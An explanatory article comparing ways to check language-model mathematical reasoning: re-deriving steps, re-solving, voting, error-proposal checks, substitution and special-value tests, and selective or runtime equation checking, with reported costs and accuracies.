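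A critic can prove this in a few lines. Subtracting each number from the largest gives n different results, starting at 0. Reversing each subtraction gives the negatives of these results, and all of them are new except 0. There are therefore at least n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1 different results.

A draft might argue that there are n(n − 1) ways to subtract one number from a different one, and that subtracting a number from itself adds the result 0. That would give n(n − 1) + 1 different results, which is never less than 2n − 1. It is true that there are at least 2n − 1 different results, but the argument is wrong because different pairs of numbers can give the same result. For example, 2 − 1 and 1 − 0 are both 1.

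The critic would not expose this mistake by writing its own proof of the conclusion or testing the conclusion on examples, because the conclusion is correct. It has to test the claim inside the argument that there are always n(n − 1) + 1 different results. For 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives seven results, but there are only five. For 0, 1 and 3, it correctly gives seven, so a critic that tried only those numbers would miss the mistake.

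A new proof shows whether a result is safe to use, while special cases are better at finding false claims within an argument. Either method can still repeat the author's error. A critic that also overlooked repeated differences might prove the step in the same faulty way, and one that assumed the numbers were unevenly spaced might never test 0, 1 and 2.

Software can make the second method more independent of the author. In ProofCouncil, the author could send questions to a separate agent with programs for algebra and number theory, and the author's instructions suggested testing conjectured identities at small values. In several cases the agent showed that intermediate claims failed, sometimes by finding counterexamples. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the agent was most useful when the draft contained concrete claims that it could check separately. A program's arithmetic does not depend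 on what the author expected, but a language model still chooses what to calculate and writes the code.

Neither method helps if author and critic misread the problem in the same way. Outside the challenge, researchers gave Schmitt and colleagues comments on 21 of ProofCouncil's attempts at the researchers' own open problems. No researcher found a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two outputs had correctly solved an easier version. Schmitt and colleagues note that the critic is unlikely to catch such misreadings because it shares the author's interpretation. QED's verifier compares the original problem word by word with the claim that the proof establishes. This can reveal a changed quantifier or an added assumption, but not a misreading of words that appear in both.

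## What re-deriving costs and when cheaper checks suffice

Re-deriving a step takes more compute than re-reading it, and that compute could instead go toward more attempts at the problem. Researchers usually measure compute in tokens. Input and output tokens need separate counts because a model can process a whole prompt at once but writes its reply one token at a time. Providers therefore generally charge several times more per output token than per input token.

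### The bill for a ten-step draft

Suppose a problem is 100 tokens long, the draft solution has ten steps of 60 tokens each, and every call also needs 200 tokens of instructions. A critic that re-reads the draft writes 50 tokens of comments on each step. A critic that re-solves the problem writes a solution as long as the draft, and a program compares the final answers.

To re-derive each step, the critic goes through the four SelfCheck stages. In each of the first two, it receives the problem and all the steps so far and replies with 30 tokens. In the third, it receives 120 tokens of premises and the 30-token target, and regenerates the step in 60 tokens. In the fourth, it receives both versions of the step and compares them in a 30-token reply.

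| Check | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the whole draft | 1 | 900 | 500 |
| Re-solving the problem | 1 | 300 | 600 |
| Re-deriving every step | 40 | 19,300 | 1,500 |

If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the three checks cost 3,400, 3,300 and 26,800 units, so re-deriving every step costs about eight times as much as either of the other checks. Most of the input for re-deriving comes from the first two stages, where the critic receives the draft from the beginning again for every step. Doubling the draft to 20 such steps would double the output tokens but multiply the input tokens by 2.6, to 50,600.

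Actual bills vary widely. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens for any of these checks, which makes output a larger part of the bill. A program can check different steps in parallel, so the wait need not be eight times as long. A critic can also stop at the first error. *Learning to Check*, which trained Llama 2 models to check and correct their own solutions, reports an average of 4.8 calls per GSM8K problem for step-by-step checking, including the original solution and any correction, and 2.6 for checking the whole solution at once. The larger of its two models solved 51.2% of the problems with step-by-step checks and 48.1% with whole-solution checks.

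### Why not count the critic's answer as another vote?

A critic that re-solves a problem produces another answer. Instead of using that answer to judge the draft, one could add it to a vote among several attempts and take the most common result. Voting needs no comparison prompt or verdict. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a vote among nine independent GPT-3.5 answers beat a debate between three copies of the model.

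Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses of a fixed budget. In one, a model writes many solutions and takes a vote. In the other, it writes fewer solutions, checks each one several times and picks the solution with the highest average score. If the model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost measured in solutions is

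C = S(1 + λV).

Voting has V = 0, so its total compute is S. With λ = 2 and 32 checks per solution, generating and checking one solution takes as much compute as generating 65 without checking them.

Earlier comparisons had ignored the compute used for checking. When Singhi and colleagues counted only solutions, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. When they counted the checks too, it needed eight times as much compute to match voting. Checking beat voting only at large budgets, because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. More votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably, but they don't help if that answer is wrong.

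| Model and problems | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed for the gain | Reported gain over voting's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |

The two smallest models had extra training as critics. Without it, a model could need up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same result. Checking helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. Even when compute was plentiful, it was best to put more of any increase into solutions than into checks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best use of ten times as much compute was to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks on each.

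These results apply to critics that read a solution and write a review. A blind re-derivation might catch more errors per check, but it would also use more compute. The formula for compute understates what checking requires because it leaves out input tokens, and a critic has to process the whole solution each time. The samples are also small, with 128 problems from MATH and 30 from AIME 2025.

### A step checker at the price of eight votes

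In a newer comparison, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) ran Theoria on small open models and counted both kinds of token. In Theoria, one model rewrites the answer as a chain of justified steps, other models judge whether each justification permits the change made in that step, and the system either certifies the answer or gives none. Precision is the share of certified answers that are right, and coverage is the share of attempts that the system certifies.

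The system used an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem. A single attempt used 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens. The system's output tokens would therefore be enough for about eight votes, and its combined input and output tokens for about 19.

The comparison with voting used 100 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, because a program can count votes for option letters without deciding whether two formulas are equivalent. Voting can also leave a question unanswered when agreement falls below a set minimum.

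| Method on GPQA | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, always answered | 100% | 56.3% |
| Vote of eight attempts | 35% | 82.9% (29 of 35) |
| Step checker, three runs | 35% | 87.6% (92 of 105) |

The step checker's lead of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. Counting only output tokens toward the budget also favours the checker, since most of its tokens are input. A vote of 30 attempts reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage, but it used 1.57 times the checker's total tokens and excluded attempts that gave no answer.

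In mathematics, the checker helped more when the unchecked answers were less accurate. On AIME 2025, it raised precision from 48.9% to 94.7%, but the system certified only 19 of 90 attempts. On a set of MATH problems that the model already solved 96.7% of the time, precision rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the system left 13% of attempts uncertified.

Coverage was low mainly because runs failed, not because the judges were strict. On AIME, 69 of the 90 attempts ended in execution errors and only two in a recorded refusal. In a separate test of 100 problems, 88 runs finished, and 52 of those failed while rewriting the answer as steps, before any judge saw them. Much of the money was therefore spent preparing for checks that never happened.

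### What a vote cannot give

A critic often has to judge a particular draft, but a vote over final answers, like a single re-solve, can only cast doubt on the draft. It cannot locate the faulty line. A student needs that location to see what went wrong, and an author needs it to repair a long calculation without starting again. Voting also doesn't work when the task is to prove a given statement, because there are no final answers to count.

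A step checker can in principle supply a checked argument as well as an answer, but its certificate may be less reliable than it appears. Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified GPQA solutions to other language models without the answer key. Depending on how the verdicts were combined, these auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the arguments, although 87.6% of the answers were right. No human judged whether the checker or the auditors were correct, and the auditors saw a shortened version of each argument, so some of their objections may be mistaken.

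### Proposing errors and then testing them

For proofs, the natural counterpart to a vote among answers is a vote among verdicts. The same critic reads the proof many times, and a program rejects it if enough of the readings find it invalid. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, compared this with a more structured check called OSVerify. It works as follows:

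1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each half again where that makes sense.
2. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the complete solution in view.
3. A second prompt takes one proposed error at a time and classifies it as unreal, minor or serious. The model does this 16 times for each proposed error.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives. A program rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

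The objective is one-sided because sound proofs of hard problems are rare and losing one is expensive. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on the false-alarm rate and measured how many invalid solutions each method rejected within that limit. With gpt-oss-120b and a limit of 5%, the results were:

| Invalid solutions rejected | Vote of 16 verdicts | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained second stage |
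|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify makes more calls than a vote of 16, so this table alone does not show that it uses tokens more efficiently. But on the FirstProof problems, Nie and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal token budgets, counting both input and output. Under the 5% limit, OSVerify rejected more invalid solutions than voting at every budget they tried. Adding votes soon stopped helping, because extra votes only give a more precise estimate of the same critic's verdict.

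The improvement matters most to the people who read the accepted proofs. If 5% of candidate proofs are sound and the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, then at the FirstProof rates an expert would read 13.8 accepted proofs for each sound one after a vote, and 9.4 after OSVerify.

Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the test, so the false-alarm rate on new problems could exceed 5%. When they allowed no false alarms instead of 5%, neither voting nor untrained OSVerify rejected any of the invalid Putnam solutions with this model. The sound Putnam solutions are official ones and the invalid ones come from models, so differences in style may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

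OSVerify is a form of re-reading, since the model sees the draft in both stages. It still does better than repeated verdicts, so a checker can use extra tokens well without re-deriving. Judging whether one stated objection is right is a narrower task than searching a whole proof for errors.

### Checks that start from the stated result

Some checks use the draft's result, but a critic cannot pass them by copying it. The critic puts the result into a different calculation and compares the outcome with a known fact. This usually takes much less work than deriving the result again.

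The prompt in *Learning to Check* has the critic check 8 + 9 = 17 with the inverse operation, 17 − 9 = 8. If the draft had 8 + 9 = 16, the subtraction would give 7 instead of 8. Because the expected 8 is already in the draft, the critic might write 16 − 9 = 8 without calculating, whereas a program would do the subtraction.

An inverse operation can catch an arithmetic error but not a wrong choice of calculation. In the example printed with that prompt, a girl has a 120-page book and reads 12 pages one day and 24 the next. The draft gives the remaining pages as 120 − 24 = 96, which leaves out the first day's reading. Adding 24 to 96 gives 120, so the inverse check passes, although the correct answer is 84.

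Suppose a draft solves x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 and gets x = 6 and y = 4. These values satisfy the first equation, but substituting them into the second gives 2 instead of 4, which exposes the error. When a system of linear equations has exactly one solution, substituting into every equation catches any wrong answer. For other problems, substitution can confirm that a value works without showing that it is the only solution. A draft that solves x² = 9 and reports only x = 3 would pass this check despite missing x = −3.

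Even quicker checks test only one property of the result. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the sum 4 × 28 + 15 = 127. The last digits show that the result must end in 7, because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7. This rules out 138 but not 137, which an extra carried 1 would produce. A rough bound on the answer's size takes a single comparison but misses every wrong value inside the bound. A result that fails either check must be wrong, but passing may be only weak evidence that it is right.

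**Special values.** To test a formula, a critic can put a number in place of the variable on both sides. The mistake in the circle draft amounts to claiming that

x² − 6x = (x − 3/2)² − 9/4.

At x = 0 both sides are 0. At x = 1 the left side is −5 and the right side is −2, so the claim is false. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d values of x, so checking three different values is enough to settle any claimed identity between quadratics. Even one value chosen at random will almost always show that a false identity fails.

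A program can do any of these calculations. Where possible, it should also make the final comparison, because a language model does not always act on its own check. Kawada and Kellis had twelve models judge a proposed answer and, in separate trials, solve the problem with that answer in view. On one set of logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected as invalid.

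### Checking some answers and leaving others alone

If most answers are right, checking all of them wastes tokens and risks making some of the right ones wrong. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small model to predict when a check would correct a wrong answer. Only the answers it flagged went back to the solver, Qwen3-4B, which had to run at least two checks, such as substituting values, testing units and bounds, or solving the problem another way. The solver was instructed to change its answer only if a check failed.

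| Policy | Answers checked | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: short first attempt | 0% | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0% |
| MATH: check every answer | 100% | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| MATH: check selectively | 48.2% | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| MATH: longer first attempt | 0% | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0% |
| GSM8K: short first attempt | 0% | 93.4% | 1,180 | 0% |
| GSM8K: check every answer | 100% | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.25% |
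| GSM8K: check selectively | 3.0% | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0% |
| GSM8K: longer first attempt | 0% | 94.5% | 1,157 | 0% |

Selective checking turned fewer right answers into wrong ones than checking everything did, and it was at least as accurate. But doubling the token limit for the first attempt did about as well on both sets of problems and used fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the higher limit even lowered average token use, because fewer attempts hit the limit and needed an extra call to extract an answer.

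Much of the apparent benefit of checking came from finishing incomplete work, so the experiment is better evidence for letting a solver finish than for checking finished answers. On GSM8K, the limit cut off 38 of the 1,319 short attempts, and checking raised accuracy on these from 15.8% to 52.6%. On the attempts that had finished normally, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A simple rule based on features such as whether the attempt had finished and how long it was did almost as well as the trained model.

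### Catching errors as the model writes them

A mistake does less harm if it is caught before the model builds on it. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used a program to monitor a model's working for complete equations and test each one by evaluating both sides, at sampled values if the equation contained variables. When the two sides differed, the program stopped the model, deleted anything written after the faulty step, added a short note with the two conflicting values, and let the model continue from there.

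A check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needed no call to a language model. The test covered five attempts at each of 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 7% |

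The gains account for any right answers that the interruptions made wrong. Almost all of the gains came from answers in which the program found an error, where accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points. Qwen3-4B still gained little overall, because a model has to be able to correct a step after the program flags it.

The program tests each equation in isolation, so it cannot detect a misread problem, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. It must also distinguish identities, which hold for all values, from conditions, which hold only for some, and it does this partly by skipping equations whose sides contain different variables. It would therefore skip the faulty line in the circle draft, (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, because the right side has no variables. It could catch the same mistake only if the model wrote out the false identity for x² − 6x. A condition such as x² = 6x has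 the same variable on both sides, so it might set off a false alarm.

### Rechecks that rarely find anything

Reasoning models already check themselves while they work, often to little effect. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 classify the steps that four reasoning models wrote on competition problems. About a third or more of the steps reflected on earlier work, and many of these rechecked a result the model had already reached. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed that result. The models also reflected more on the easier MATH problems than on the harder AIME ones, where errors were more likely.

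A recheck can be useful even when it confirms a result. Long and colleagues interrupted rechecks with a note telling the model to move on. Stopping every recheck they detected shortened the working by 11% to 13% on average, but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Stopping only those that resembled past rechecks with no effect shortened it by 8% to 9%, while average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. The few rechecks that find errors therefore matter, and a record of past results can help identify them.

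### Which steps to re-derive

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of re-deriving a step with its cost. Let e be the chance that the step is wrong, given any checks it has already passed, and let g be the share of such errors that re-deriving would catch. M is the cost of missing the error and c the cost of the derivation. A derivation may also reject a correct step, with chance f, and settling that false alarm costs r. Re-deriving is worthwhile if

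e × g × M > c + (1 − e) × f × r.

In the ten-step example, re-deriving takes 2,680 units per step. Suppose it catches half of the remaining errors and rejects 3% of correct steps, and settling each false alarm takes one re-solve, or 3,300 units. If 5% of the steps being checked are wrong, re-deriving is worthwhile when a missed error would lead to a loss of more than about 111,000 units, or 34 re-solves. If a check that takes fewer units has already lowered the error rate to 0.5%, the loss would have to be about ten times as large.

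It makes sense to run quick checks first. A solution to a linear system that passes substitution needs no second derivation, however important it is. A change of variables that twenty later lines depend on should be re-derived if no quick test can settle it, because a mistake there would spoil all of them. The same applies to dividing a sum into cases or deciding what the problem asks for, but for these steps the critic should go back to the problem statement instead of accepting the step's stated aim.

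When only the final answer matters, the critic can re-solve the problem first and re-derive the draft's steps only if the two answers disagree. If 30% of drafts disagree, this uses an average of 3,300 + 0.3 × 26,800 = 11,340 units per draft, compared with 26,800 for re-deriving the steps of every draft. However, it accepts drafts that reach the right answer by faulty steps.
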